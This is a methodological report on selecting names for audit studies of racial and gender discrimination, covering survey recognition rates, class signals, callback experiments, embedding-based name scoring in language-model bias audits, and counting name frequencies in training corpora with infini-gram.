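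No name in this database reached 100 percent recognition. The most recognized Black name was Lakisha Jackson, at 89.1 percent, and the most recognized White name was Thomas Wagner, at 93.1 percent. Wei Li reached 91 percent, while Julio Perez and Guadalupe Rodriguez tied at 87.5 percent. Some of the misses may come from careless respondents, whom the database flags so that users can exclude them. Respondents identified names from their own group more accurately (85 percent correct) than names from other groups (71 percent). Crabtree and colleagues therefore suggest using the ratings of respondents who resemble the people in the planned experiment.

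A recognition rate leaves out how the remaining respondents answered. Suppose 60 percent of people think a name is Black and 35 percent think it is White. For another name, 60 percent answer Black, 15 percent White, 15 percent Hispanic and 10 percent don't know. Both names have the same recognition rate, but many more people take the first one for a White name, which is the worse mistake in a comparison of Black and White applicants. The rating gap measures this difference by subtracting the rating for a name's second most likely racial group from the rating for its most likely group. The gap is 25 points for the first name and 45 for the second.

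The rating gap can rank names very differently from the likelihood ratio. Bertrand and Mullainathan reported only the share of respondents who chose the expected race, but that share limits how large or small each gap can be. If 65.4 percent took Neil for a White name, the second most chosen group received between 0 and 34.6 percent, so the rating gap is between 31 and 65 points.

| Name | Expected race | Likelihood ratio in Massachusetts | Recognition rate in Chicago | Possible rating gap, in points |
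|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jermaine | Black | 90.5 | 100% | 100 |
| Leroy | Black | 44.5 | 93.3% | 87 to 93 |
| Tremayne | Black | infinite | 89.7% | 79 to 90 |
| Geoffrey | White | infinite | 73.1% | 46 to 73 |
| Brendan | White | infinite | 66.7% | 33 to 67 |
| Neil | White | infinite | 65.4% | 31 to 65 |

Leroy has the lowest likelihood ratio in the experiment, yet its rating gap is wider than those of Geoffrey, Brendan and Neil no matter how the other respondents answered. The difference between Leroy and Tremayne is only about one respondent, which means little. The mismatch between ratios and ratings arises partly because a name can have an infinite ratio even when several babies in the other group received it. People may also think of Neil as an ordinary name rather than a White one.

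People may also associate a name with Black people more strongly than birth records do. In the New York records, only 56 percent of Keishas and 61 percent of Leroys had Black mothers, but more than 90 percent of survey respondents in Chicago identified both names as Black. These names work well for studying how employers react to applicants they believe to be Black, but are less suitable for estimating how people with these names fare, since many of them are not Black.

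### The class signal

The best-recognized names convey more than race. Respondents in the 2023 database thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be citizens than people with White names. The best-recognized names also differ widely in perceived education and income, so Crabtree and colleagues warn against trying to isolate the effect of race by simply taking the best-recognized name from each group.

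Three of the five surveys in the 2022 study of race and class by Crabtree and colleagues are the ones behind the database. In those three, respondents guessed each person's race before guessing education and income, which may have brought stereotypes to mind. The fourth survey asked its 5,631 respondents only a question about class, and they still ranked White, Black and Hispanic names in that order.

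In the fifth survey, stating a person's degree did not remove the class signal. Each of the 1,858 respondents read one sentence that gave a name and either a high school degree or a bachelor's degree from a state or Ivy League school. The survey did not include Hispanic names, so it did not test whether a stated degree would reduce the larger penalty they carry.

Choosing Black and White names that suggest the same class can weaken the racial signal. In the fourth survey, respondents placed most of the White names above most of the Black ones in class, so few of them could be matched. The Black names that suggest a higher class are also likely to resemble Jalen and Nia, which many people don't recognize as Black. Darolia's choice of first names weakened the racial signal in a similar way.

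Holding perceived class constant may also remove part of the effect of race. If employers assume that an applicant is poor because they believe the applicant is Black, that assumption is one way race affects hiring. Crabtree and colleagues leave it to the researcher to decide whether to study race with class held constant or everything employers infer from a Black name.

The link between minority names and low status varies by country. In *Beware of names* (2026), Alisia Bauer and Anna Zamberlan collected nearly 18,000 evaluations of names from 900 people in Italy, Germany and the United States. They tested about 120 first names and 120 surnames in each country. Respondents in Italy and the United States gave lower status to names they took to belong to an ethnic minority, but respondents in Germany did not. An American list of names, or an American correction for class, may therefore not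 work elsewhere.

Bauer and Zamberlan also tested how well names chosen to signal status do so. The median difference between high-status and low-status names was at least one point on an 11-point scale in every country and two points in Germany, but the ratings of the two sets overlapped considerably, especially in the United States. Names that seemed older received higher status ratings, so researchers who match names on class may also need to check how old the names seem.

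Respondents identified gender more accurately, but they still thought the person was a man in more than 6 percent of American evaluations of women's names and more than 5 percent of German ones. Errors of this size would shrink a measured gender gap only slightly, and they probably cluster in a few ambiguous names that a designer can drop.

### Asking the audited model

When a language model screens the résumés, human ratings of the names may not match the model's associations. The simplest check is to prompt the model to infer the gender and ethnicity of each name. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, did this in an audit of eight AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, with 18 names meant to signal Black, Hispanic or White men and women. All of the models inferred the intended gender and ethnicity for every name.

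Webster treats this only as evidence that the models registered the signal. To show that the names are associated with the groups, he relies on census surnames and on Rosenman and colleagues' voter data. Using separate evidence is sensible, because a model's answer doesn't prove who has a particular name.

A model that answers correctly when asked about a name may also not use that name when scoring a résumé. And because every name passed the check, the results can't distinguish strong signals from weak ones. A designer could learn more by asking the model to assign each name a probability for every group, then computing the rating gap. However, asking one model thirty times would not be equivalent to surveying thirty people.

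### Scoring names by embedding similarity

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, went further and used a model to choose the names. He wanted names for five groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab) and scored candidates with an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers. Texts that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. The procedure had five steps:

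1. He took the 1,000 most frequent first names for each racial category in Rosenman and colleagues' dictionary and merged them into one pool.
2. He ran each name through the embedding model, which gave him a list of 3,072 numbers for it.
3. For each group, he did the same with six to ten phrases, such as "African American person" and "Black American community," and averaged the results. This average is the group's anchor.
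4. He computed the cosine similarity between each name and each anchor. This number is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common.
5. He subtracted the highest similarity to any other group from the similarity to the target group:

score = similarity to the target group's anchor − highest similarity to another group's anchor

If a name had a similarity of 0.34 to the Black anchor, 0.27 to the White anchor and less to the other anchors, its score as a Black name would be 0.07. The score is like the rating gap but uses similarities instead of survey ratings. Törnberg removed names that were close to several anchors, then kept the 20 highest-scoring men's names and the 20 highest-scoring women's names for each group.

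He used embeddings because many names are common in several groups at once, which makes frequency alone a poor guide. A likelihood ratio also solves this problem, and the dictionary he started from contains the figures needed to calculate one.

Some names on the resulting list don't seem to fit their category. The Arab names include Rajesh, which is Indian, Alain, which is French, and Arlene, an ordinary English name. The dictionary has no Arab category, and these names passed the extra checks Törnberg had added for this group. The Black names include Chadwick, Luther and Harriet. The embedding model may link these to famous Black Americans, such as Chadwick Boseman, Martin Luther King and Harriet Tubman, rather than to the race of most people who have them. An employer would be unlikely to read Harriet on a résumé as a Black name.

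Törnberg then had 19 language models judge short self-introductions that differed only in the name. Eighteen of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined than people with White names, by 6 percentage points on average across the models. But all 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average.

Choosing names in this way is partly circular. Suppose two names are equally common among Black Americans, but one appears mostly in writing about poor Black neighborhoods and the other in all kinds of writing. The embedding model will probably place the first name closer to "Black American community," so that name is selected. The other name is left out, even though people who have it are just as likely to be Black. If the audit then finds that language models associate Black names with poverty, the selection has produced part of the finding. The audit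 measures how models treat the names they associate most strongly with a group, which may overstate the bias that most members of the group face.

Törnberg scored the names with an embedding model rather than the models he audited, which reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. The embedding model comes from OpenAI, as do eight of the 19 audited models, and language models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

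A name's similarity to an anchor phrase reflects race along with every other association the two share, and the designer can't tell which of them produced a high score. Human surveys have a milder version of this problem. The Black names that people recognize best tend to be those that less educated mothers choose, but respondents are at least answering a direct question about race.

It is safer to choose names from population records and human ratings before asking the model which race it associates with each name. The designer should keep the names that the model doesn't associate with the intended race and report their results separately. If the model treats Black applicants differently only when it associates their names with Black people, race is a more likely explanation than some other property of the names.

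## Field experiments: does unfamiliarity explain the callback gap?

If employers penalize unfamiliar names, then among names that signal the same race and gender, the rarer ones should get fewer callbacks. Race could not explain that difference. Several researchers have looked for this pattern, or for similar effects of class and pronunciation, mostly by reanalyzing experiments designed for another purpose.

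### Callbacks name by name

Bertrand and Mullainathan published a callback rate for each of their 36 first names, and the rates differ widely. The rate for Aisha was 2.2 percent, while the rate for Ebony was 9.6 percent, almost exactly the average for White names. Among White men's names, the rate was 5.9 percent for Todd and 15.9 percent for Brad.

Much of this variation could be luck. Each woman's name appeared on about 200 résumés and each man's name on only about 70, so the difference between Todd and Brad is about seven callbacks. The table compares the spread of the nine rates in each group with the spread chance would produce if employers found all nine names equally attractive. Spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the group's average.

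| Group | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Actual spread, in points | Spread expected from chance | Correlation with mothers' education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | Emily, 7.9% | Kristen and Carrie, 13.1% | 1.9 | 2.1 | −0.32 |
| Black women | Aisha, 2.2% | Ebony, 9.6% | 2.6 | 1.7 | −0.38 |
| White men | Todd, 5.9% | Brad, 15.9% | 3.4 | 3.4 | −0.03 |
| Black men | Rasheed, 3.0% | Jermaine, 9.6% | 2.3 | 2.8 | −0.60 |

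Callback rates vary by clearly more than chance would predict only among the Black women's names. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran a formal test and reached the same conclusion.

The last column shows their test for class. For each name, they looked up the share of mothers who had finished high school. If employers were reacting to class, names chosen by better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks. The correlation was negative in all four groups, though never statistically significant. Aisha had the best-educated mothers of any Black woman's name in the experiment and the lowest callback rate, while Leroy had the least educated mothers of any Black man's name and nearly the highest rate.

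They tested for rarity the same way, using each name's frequency in place of mothers' education. They found no systematic tendency for more frequent names to get more callbacks, but they gave no figures for this test.

Neither test had much power to detect a relationship. With nine names, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between frequency and callbacks were 0.5, which would be a strong relationship, a test on nine names would detect it only about one time in four. A measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value from about −0.66 to 0.66. These figures are optimistic, because they don't account for chance variation in each name's callback rate, which weakens the measured correlation. The frequency test therefore doesn't rule out a substantial penalty on rare names.

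### Names that are hard to pronounce

Ge and Wu (2024), in *How Do You Say Your Name?*, later reanalyzed the same experiment and did find a pattern within the Black names. They scored each first name by how hard it would be for a native English speaker to pronounce, using a program that combines how common the name's letter sequences and sound sequences are in English. Jermaine is of average difficulty, Aisha is about one standard deviation harder, and Lakisha about two.

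Among the 2,435 résumés with Black names, a one-standard-deviation increase in difficulty lowered the callback rate by 1.1 percentage points, or 1.4 points after adjusting for gender, name length and résumé contents. That is a large effect when the average rate is 6.45 percent. When Ge and Wu analyzed all the résumés and included both race and difficulty, the penalty for a Black name fell from 3.2 points to 1.8. They conclude that difficulty explains nearly half of the racial gap.

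This estimate is less certain than its standard errors imply, because they treat résumés sent to different employers as independent evidence, while difficulty varies only by name and there are only 18 Black names. When Ge and Wu compare the names themselves, the correlation between difficulty and callbacks is −0.49, with a p-value of 0.04 (a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time). Much of this correlation depends on Ebony and Kenya, the two easiest names, which both had high callback rates. Without them, it weakens to −0.30 and is no longer significant. Some weakening is expected, since dropping the two easiest names removes much of the variation in difficulty. But callback rates also differ between names of nearly equal difficulty: 8.4 percent for Latoya and 3.8 percent for Keisha.

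Nearly all the White names are easy to pronounce, so difficulty and race overlap heavily in this experiment, and a regression cannot separate them well. Among weaker résumés, adding the difficulty score reduces the penalty for a Black name from 2.3 points to practically zero. Ge and Wu suggest that employers make the effort to process a difficult name only when the applicant looks promising. That may be true, but employers seem unlikely to ignore race altogether when they read weaker résumés, so the score may be measuring some of the effect of race.

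The best support for their conclusion comes from another experiment, in which the economist Philip Oreopoulos sent résumés to Canadian employers under English, Indian, Pakistani and Chinese names, among others. Ge and Wu scored the full names for difficulty and found that more difficult ones got fewer callbacks in all three Asian groups. For example, Min Liu got callbacks 11.3 percent of the time and Xiuying Zhang 7.4 percent, while Tara Singh got 10.3 percent and Priyanka Kaur 7.6 percent. Across the three groups, a one-standard-deviation increase in difficulty lowered the callback rate by about 0.8 percentage points. However, adjusting for difficulty reduced the penalties relative to English names by much less than in the American data: 22 percent for Indian names, 14 percent for Pakistani names and 7 percent for Chinese names. In a third audit, by John Nunley and colleagues, the adjustment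 reduced the penalty for Black names by about 15 percent. That audit used only eight names, so it provides little evidence either way.

An invented name can be easy to pronounce if its syllables are familiar, and a common name can be hard to pronounce if its spelling is unusual. But rarity and difficulty overlap, because names with unusual sequences of letters tend to be rare. Relatively few Americans are named Ebony or Kenya, but almost everyone knows the words. Employers may have been more comfortable with these names because the names are easy to say or because employers had seen the words in print many times, and it is hard to tell which.

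Ge and Wu tested for an effect of commonness only in a separate dataset of 1,510 economics PhD job candidates, where an increase of one standard deviation in difficulty was associated with a 3-point lower chance of an academic job. They added a control for whether a candidate's first name or surname was among the 50 most common in the United States. It made no significant difference, and the estimate for difficulty barely changed. But this is a crude measure of rarity, since it puts the 51st most common name in the same category as a name that only one person has. They did not report any analysis that adjusts for frequency in the two audits.

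They recommend that researchers choose names of similar difficulty for every group. This is sensible, and much easier than adjusting for difficulty statistically after the experiment, but names of similar difficulty may not be equally common.

### A third group of names

Jacquemet and Yannelis tried to separate race from unfamiliarity by including foreign names in their audit alongside Anglo-Saxon and African-American ones. They answered 330 job ads in the Chicago area, sending one résumé of each kind to every ad. They made the foreign names by mixing names from the Balkans and the Caucasus, as in Aferdita Dzaghig and Sofiko Kushtrim. In a survey of Illinois college students, at least three-quarters could not name an origin for any of the five foreign names. All the applicants were women, and the résumés made this clear with details such as membership in a women's professional group.

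Applicants with Anglo-Saxon names received callbacks 23.0 percent of the time, compared with 15.8 percent for African-American names and 16.4 percent for foreign names. Employers evidently penalize some names that do not signal that the applicant is Black. It is less certain whether they penalize foreign and African-American names equally. Only 36 employers treated those two applicants differently, with 19 calling back only the one with the foreign name and 17 only the one with the African-American name. With so few employers, the true difference could be anything from 3 percentage points in favor of African-American names to about 4 in favor of foreign names.

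The third group measures the combined effect of every difference between the foreign and Anglo-Saxon names. Employers had probably never seen the foreign names before and may have found them hard to pronounce. They may also have assumed that the applicant was an immigrant, spoke poor English or needed a visa. The 6.6-point penalty therefore can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone. If those assumptions hurt the applicants, unfamiliarity accounted for less than 6.6 points.

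The comparison makes it harder to explain the whole racial gap by unfamiliarity. Few Chicago employers can have found Ebony or Latoya as unfamiliar as Aferdita or Dziella. If only unfamiliarity mattered, the foreign names should have done clearly worse than the African-American names, and they did not. This reasoning fails only if employers treat slightly unfamiliar names as harshly as completely unfamiliar ones, or if something else about the foreign names helped the applicants.

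Results by location point weakly in the same direction. The penalty on foreign names was 4.3 points in the city and 8.9 points in the suburbs, where the population is much more White. A name like Aferdita is presumably just as unfamiliar to employers in both places, so a penalty for unfamiliarity alone should have been about the same. But the difference between the two penalties could easily be due to chance.

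To isolate unfamiliarity, a researcher would need rare names that employers still recognize as White and American. Rarity would be an unlikely explanation for the gap if résumés with these names got as many callbacks as those with Emily or Kristen, and a serious one if they got as few as those with Lakisha.

### Class and migration signals in letters to legislators

The tests of excludability that cover the most names come from politics. Butler and Homola found no significant correlation between the replies a name received from state legislators and the class or politics of its bearers, but their estimates were imprecise. For Black names, the correlation between replies and a combined measure of income, education, home value and voter turnout was −0.31, with a plausible range of −0.61 to 0.06. This largely rules out a strong preference for Black names whose bearers are richer and more politically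 active, but the ranges for White and Latino names extend up to 0.25 and 0.38.

Butler and Homola also checked whether class and politics could account for the racial gap. White legislators answered about 58 percent of emails from White names and 50 percent of those from Black names. Adjusting for the class and party of each name's bearers did not shrink the gap. If anything, the gap grew slightly.

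Neither test concerns rarity, and the White names in this experiment were on average almost ten times as common as the Black names. The 46 White first names matched 6.2 million people in the voter database, or about 134,000 per name, while the 29 Black first names matched about 405,000 people, or 14,000 per name. Butler and Homola got the same results when they excluded names with 2,000 or fewer matches. But this exclusion leaves most of the imbalance in place, so a penalty on rare names could still have contributed to the gap in replies.

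Landgrave and Weller (2022), in *Do Name-based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, reached the opposite conclusion about class. They combined a survey of how people perceive names with a new audit of state legislators. In the survey, names changed respondents' beliefs about a person's class and migrant status as well as their minority status. In the audit, legislators replied less often to people whose names were associated with a lower class, even among names from the same racial group. Excludability therefore fails if the aim is to measure a reaction to race alone.

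The two pairs of researchers measured class differently, which may explain the conflict. Butler and Homola used facts about the people who have each name, while Landgrave and Weller used what survey respondents believed about them. Legislators react to what they believe about a sender, so the second measure is closer to what might influence a reply. Ratings are therefore a better way to check for a class effect than records. Class may matter less to employers than to legislators. Legislators have political reasons to care about a constituent's class, and they learn less about a person from an email than employers do from a résumé.

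### Choosing control names

Most of these studies tried to deal with confounding after the experiment. Simonsohn (2015), in *How to Study Discrimination (or Anything) With Names; If You Must*, argues that researchers should prevent it when they choose the names. He is skeptical of Bertrand and Mullainathan's class test because it relied on a noisy measure and few names.

His preferred solution is to signal race or gender without names. He cites one experiment on gender in which the researchers used only pronouns. For researchers who do use names, he makes two suggestions. The simpler one is to use many names, perhaps 20 for each group instead of one or two. If a researcher compares only Jennifer with John, the result may reflect age, because Jennifers are mostly of one generation. Such peculiarities tend to cancel out with 20 names for each gender, but a longer list does not remove a difference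 in class or rarity that most of its names share.

Simonsohn therefore also recommends actively choosing control names that would get the same response as the name under study if the researcher's hypothesis were false. For example, if employers do not discriminate by race, they should like Jamal and his White counterpart equally well. Greg may not meet this standard because it sounds more middle-class. Simonsohn suggests comparing Jamal with White names that also suggest low status, such as Bubba or Billy Bob, or with names whose bearers have a similar distribution of occupations, zip codes or criminal records.

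He had used the method himself to study whether people tend to marry someone with a similar name, such as Eric and Erica. Erics might marry Ericas simply because the two names are popular in the same generation and social circles. He therefore looked for other men's names whose bearers marry women with much the same names as Erics do, leaving out names that begin with E. The best matches were Joseph, Frank and Carl. If similarity between names doesn't matter, men with these names should marry Ericas as often as Erics do, and he found that they did.

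Control names can introduce new differences, however. Bubba may suggest low status, but it also suggests a rural Southerner and sounds like a nickname, which would be odd on a résumé. A researcher who matches names on one characteristic should check whether they differ on others.

Simonsohn sent a draft to Sendhil Mullainathan, who replied that it wasn't clear that studies of race should control for class, since the two are correlated in real life. The disagreement is about the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate. It could be the difference in treatment between two applicants whose names suggest different races but are otherwise alike, or the total difference in treatment between applicants with Black names and applicants with White names, whatever the reason.

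The first estimand requires Black and White names that match on everything else that might affect the response. The second requires names in the proportions in which Black and White applicants actually have them. The usual list of highly distinctive names is not ideal for either, since it is neither matched nor representative.

Mullainathan's argument is stronger for class than for rarity. An employer who assumes that an applicant is poor because the applicant is Black is reacting to race. But one who dislikes unfamiliar names would react the same way to an unfamiliar White name, so a penalty on rare names belongs only in the second estimand. An employer could also reduce that penalty by different means, such as hiding names.

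### Two audits with different names

A large audit by David Deming and colleagues shows that the callback gap may depend heavily on the list of names. They mainly studied how employers view degrees from for-profit colleges, but they also varied the names on 10,484 résumés. Employers responded to 8.2 percent of them, almost exactly the rate in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study in Boston and Chicago, but did not prefer White applicants. Simonsohn (2016), in *Greg vs. Jamal*, calculated that résumés with White names were 0.4 percentage points less likely to get a callback than the others. The margin of error ran from 1.3 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, well below the 3.2-point advantage that Bertrand and Mullainathan found.

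Simonsohn asked for the newer audit's names and noticed that many of the Black ones, such as Malik, Darius and Andre, seemed to suggest a higher class than the older audit's Rasheed, Leroy and Jamal. He ran an online survey in which 202 people compared a Black name from each audit, and they tended to associate the newer audit's names with higher status. In a second survey, 201 people guessed the race of some of the names. They recognized the newer audit's Black names as Black somewhat less often than the older audit's, but still far more often than they judged the White names to be Black. Weak recognition could have reduced the racial gap in callbacks but is unlikely to have eliminated it.

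His tentative explanation is that employers in both audits reacted to class. Rarity would explain the results just as well, since Andre is much more common than Rasheed. The newer names differ from the older ones in both class associations and rarity, so comparing the audits cannot show which mattered.

The result may also be unrelated to the names. Because of a programming error, Deming and colleagues could not tell their Black résumés from their Hispanic ones, so they compared White applicants with the two groups combined. If employers favored Hispanic applicants, that could have hidden a penalty on Black ones. The jobs also differed between the studies. Where the ad required a college degree, the results were too imprecise to exclude a White advantage of 2.5 points. Only an experiment that used both lists of names for the same jobs could show whether the names made the difference.

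### The evidence from large employers

The largest experiment is also the most informative test of differences between names. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters applied for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in four pairs, each with one Black and one White name.

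For each combination of race and gender, the researchers took the nine first names from the Boston and Chicago experiment and added ten more from a database of speeding tickets issued in North Carolina between 2006 and 2018. To choose the new names, they kept those for which more than 90 percent of bearers were of one race, then picked the most common among people born from 1974 to 1979. They took surnames from the 2010 census, choosing ones that were strongly associated with one race and had at least 10,000 bearers. Combining the first names and surnames gave about 500 full names per group, and no company received the same name twice.

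In Kline and colleagues' experiment, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with White names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. But contact rates did not differ detectably between first names of the same race and gender. The smallest p-value in the four groups was 0.24, so differences this large would often arise by chance. Surnames made no detectable difference either. Kline and colleagues conclude that a distinctive name mainly signals the applicant's race and gender to the employer.

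This null result is much more informative than the earlier ones because each first name appeared on about 1,100 applications. Chance would typically move a name's contact rate by only about 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 24 percent. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, it would move the rate for a Black woman's name by 1.7 points, compared with an average of 6.5 percent.

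The result also limits how much of the racial gap rarity could explain. Suppose employers at these companies ignored race and penalized only rare names, and that 80 percent of the Black names and 20 percent of the White names were rare, as in the first example in this report. The penalty on a rare name would have to be 2.1/0.6 = 3.5 points to produce a gap of 2.1 points. Within each group, that penalty would give the names' callback rates a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With 19 names in each group and 1,100 applications per name, a test would detect differences of that size about three times in four, and would be very unlikely to miss them in all four groups.

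A smaller penalty on rare names could have gone undetected and still account for part of the gap. These are also large companies filling entry-level jobs, and their recruiters may pay less attention to individual names than the employers who advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. The test would also fail if employers found nearly all the Black names unfamiliar and nearly all the White names familiar, because names within each group would then hardly differ in familiarity. But the list of Black men's names includes both Jamal and Tremayne, which few recruiters are likely to find equally unfamiliar.

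## Text counts: estimating how often a language model has met a name

The number of people who have a name is a poor guide to how often it appears in a language model's training text, because writers mention famous, historical and fictional people far more often than ordinary people with the same names. Luke, for example, appears in every copy of the New Testament and in many articles about *Star Wars*, regardless of how many living people have the name.

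Some recent work still relies on population counts. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose the more popular name. But the names came from Social Security birth data, so the result cannot show whether frequency in text explains the preference. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) matched names on their counts in Florida's voter file. They acknowledge that they could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training data.

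Text written by models may widen the difference. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compares the names that models give their characters with civil registries, and finds that individual models use certain names especially often. Gemini Flash Lite, for instance, does this with Elias in several languages. If developers train new models on such stories, Elias will become more frequent in the training text even if no more parents choose it.

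### Counting a name, step by step

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, published text counts for about 120 first names, which they needed for an audit. Their count for Kenya shows the procedure:

1. Choose a corpus that resembles the model's training text in language, date and kinds of source. The developer of the underlying model, Mistral 7B, has not released its training text, so Wilson and Caliskan used Dolma, an open English corpus of about three trillion tokens, as a proxy.
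2. Search for the exact string. Dolma contained "Kenya" 21,286,328 times.
3. Settle capitalization and word boundaries. A search that ignores capitals counts every "may" as May, and one that ignores word boundaries also counts "Mayor." A search for the capitalized form alone misses names typed in lowercase or, as at the top of many résumés, entirely in capitals. Whatever the rule, it should be the same for every name.
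4. Take the natural logarithm, which is 16.87 for Kenya. If a count is zero, add 1 to every count first.

Averaging the logarithms of the counts keeps one very large count from dominating a list. The name Kenya alone raises the average count of the 20 Black women's names from 0.79 million to 1.81 million. If the designer averages the logarithms and converts the result back, Kenya raises it only from about 360,000 to 440,000. A difference of 0.69 between two natural logarithms means that one name is twice as frequent as the other.

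### How infini-gram counts any string

Reading three trillion tokens for every search would take far too long. A table of all phrases is not practical either: for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token phrases alone would fill 28 terabytes. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, solved the problem with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the text that begins there. For the sentence "May met Kenya in May," the sorted list looks like this:

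| Place in list | Text from that position onward | Position in sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | in May | 4 |
| 2 | Kenya in May | 3 |
| 3 | May | 5 |
| 4 | May met Kenya in May | 1 |
| 5 | met Kenya in May | 2 |

Sorting puts all occurrences of a string next to each other. "May" occupies places 3 and 4, so it occurs twice. The same list gives the count for "May met" or any longer phrase. To find the first and last places, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the string, and repeats this on the other half. With three trillion entries, this takes about 42 steps. On the 1.4-trillion-token corpus, infini-gram returned a count in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

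The index stores tokens instead of letters. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for its public search service, a search matches only at token boundaries. If the tokenizer splits "Jacksonville" into "Jackson" and "ville," a search for Jackson will count the city too. Tokens also usually include the space before a word, so a search can miss a name that directly follows a bracket or quotation mark.

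*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes the raw characters instead and compresses the index to 44 percent of the size of the text. Searches are slower but still take less than half a second for a short string. They are case-sensitive and ignore word boundaries, so "May" also matches "Maybe" and "Mayor." One solution is to count "May" with a space before it, then subtract the counts for the same string followed by each letter of the alphabet.

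### Dolma and the corpora available in 2026

Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 81 percent of the tokens in the Dolma corpus (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024). Computer code supplies 13 percent, Reddit posts 3 percent, scientific papers 2 percent, and out-of-copyright books and Wikipedia together less than half of 1 percent. The web pages come from crawls between 2020 and mid-2023. Soldaini and colleagues removed pages not in English, repeated paragraphs, and sentences that their software classified as toxic, which helped reduce about 200 terabytes of raw text to 11.

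Nobody can now repeat Wilson and Caliskan's searches on the same public index. The size they give for Dolma matches version 1.6, and infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024) announced that the service would replace that version with 1.7 in July 2024. A sample of version 1.6 is still available but has only 0.3 percent of the tokens, so it should contain Latisha about 140 times and Latisha Williams less than once.

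The two services now offer several larger or newer corpora:

| Corpus | Size | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 4.61 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| DCLM-baseline (filtered web pages) | 4.34 trillion tokens | both |
| Dolma 1.7 | 2.60 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| RedPajama | 1.39 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| The Pile | 0.38 trillion tokens | both |
| C4 | 0.20 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
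| Common Crawl, January to July 2025 | 65 terabytes of text | infini-gram mini |

Neither service lists Dolma 3, the successor to Dolma. Ai2's *Olmo 3 pre-training* page offers the data for download, so a designer with enough storage could build an index. *Cascade* (2026) describes how to build one with graphics processors when a corpus is too large to fit in memory.

The choice of corpus can greatly affect a count. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* gives examples in which "University of Washington" occurs 3.2 million times in DCLM-baseline and 0.9 million times in the January 2025 crawl. Relative to the amount of text, the phrase is about twice as frequent in DCLM-baseline, probably in part because its filters keep English pages and favor informative ones.

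### A string is not a person

Text counts are inaccurate mainly because many occurrences of the string don't refer to a person. Wilson and Caliskan also counted each first name followed by Williams, the surname on all their résumés, and the two counts often disagree.

| First name | Occurrences of the first name | Occurrences with "Williams" | First-name occurrences per full name |
|---|---|---|---|
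| May | 280,705,894 | 4,494 | 62,462 |
| Kenya | 21,286,328 | 588 | 36,201 |
| Hope | 57,316,784 | 3,952 | 14,503 |
| Jackson | 48,887,180 | 9,090 | 5,378 |
| Virginia | 55,841,100 | 11,137 | 5,014 |
| Anna | 21,430,782 | 14,431 | 1,485 |
| Keisha | 411,980 | 1,029 | 400 |
| Tamika | 170,511 | 1,749 | 97 |

May occurs more often than the other 19 names on its list combined, mostly because web pages are full of dates. News and travel writing inflates the count for Kenya. Jackson is a common surname and the name of several cities, Virginia is a state, and Hope is an ordinary word that is capitalized at the start of a sentence. In Dolma, the strings Kenya and Anna are almost equally frequent, but Anna Williams occurs about 25 times as often as Kenya Williams. The string Kenya is also 52 times as frequent as Keisha, but Keisha Williams occurs more often than Kenya Williams.

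Some inflated counts have no obvious cause. Lawanda occurs 1.24 million times, more than ten times as often as Latoya, but Lawanda Williams occurs only 121 times, compared with 700 for Latoya Williams. Repeated spam pages could be responsible. Both search tools can retrieve the text around a match, so a designer can find out by reading a few dozen matches.

Full-name counts also have errors. Dolma contains "John Williams" 643,330 times, but many of those mentions refer to the composer of the music for *Star Wars*. "Ricky Williams", the name of a well-known American football player, is more than seven times as frequent as "Nicholas Williams", although Nicholas is the more frequent first name. The search can also match two words that don't form a name, as in "In May Williams resigned," and it misses mentions that include a middle name or initial.

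A count with one surname also underestimates how common a first name is if its bearers usually have other surnames. Mohammad occurs 4.6 million times in Dolma, but Mohammad Williams occurs three times. Few people named Mohammad have the surname Williams, so the second count gives almost no information about how familiar a model is with Mohammad.

These errors are large enough to reorder a whole list. The rank correlation between first-name and full-name counts (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship) is only 0.32 for the 20 Black women's names and 0.03 for the 20 Black men's names. Leaving out Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad raises the men's correlation to 0.55, so much of the disagreement in the men's list comes from the choice of surname.

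### Four remedies

A designer can try to count only the people. Person-name recognition software labels each mention as a person, place, organization or something else. Running it on trillions of tokens is expensive, but a random sample of matches is enough:

estimated mentions of people = string count × share of sampled matches that refer to a person

Suppose 10 of 500 sampled matches for Kenya refer to a person. The estimated number of matches that refer to a person is then 2 percent of the 21.3 million total, or about 426,000, with a range of error from roughly 200,000 to 780,000. This estimate is imprecise, but much better than the raw count, which is about 50 times too high.

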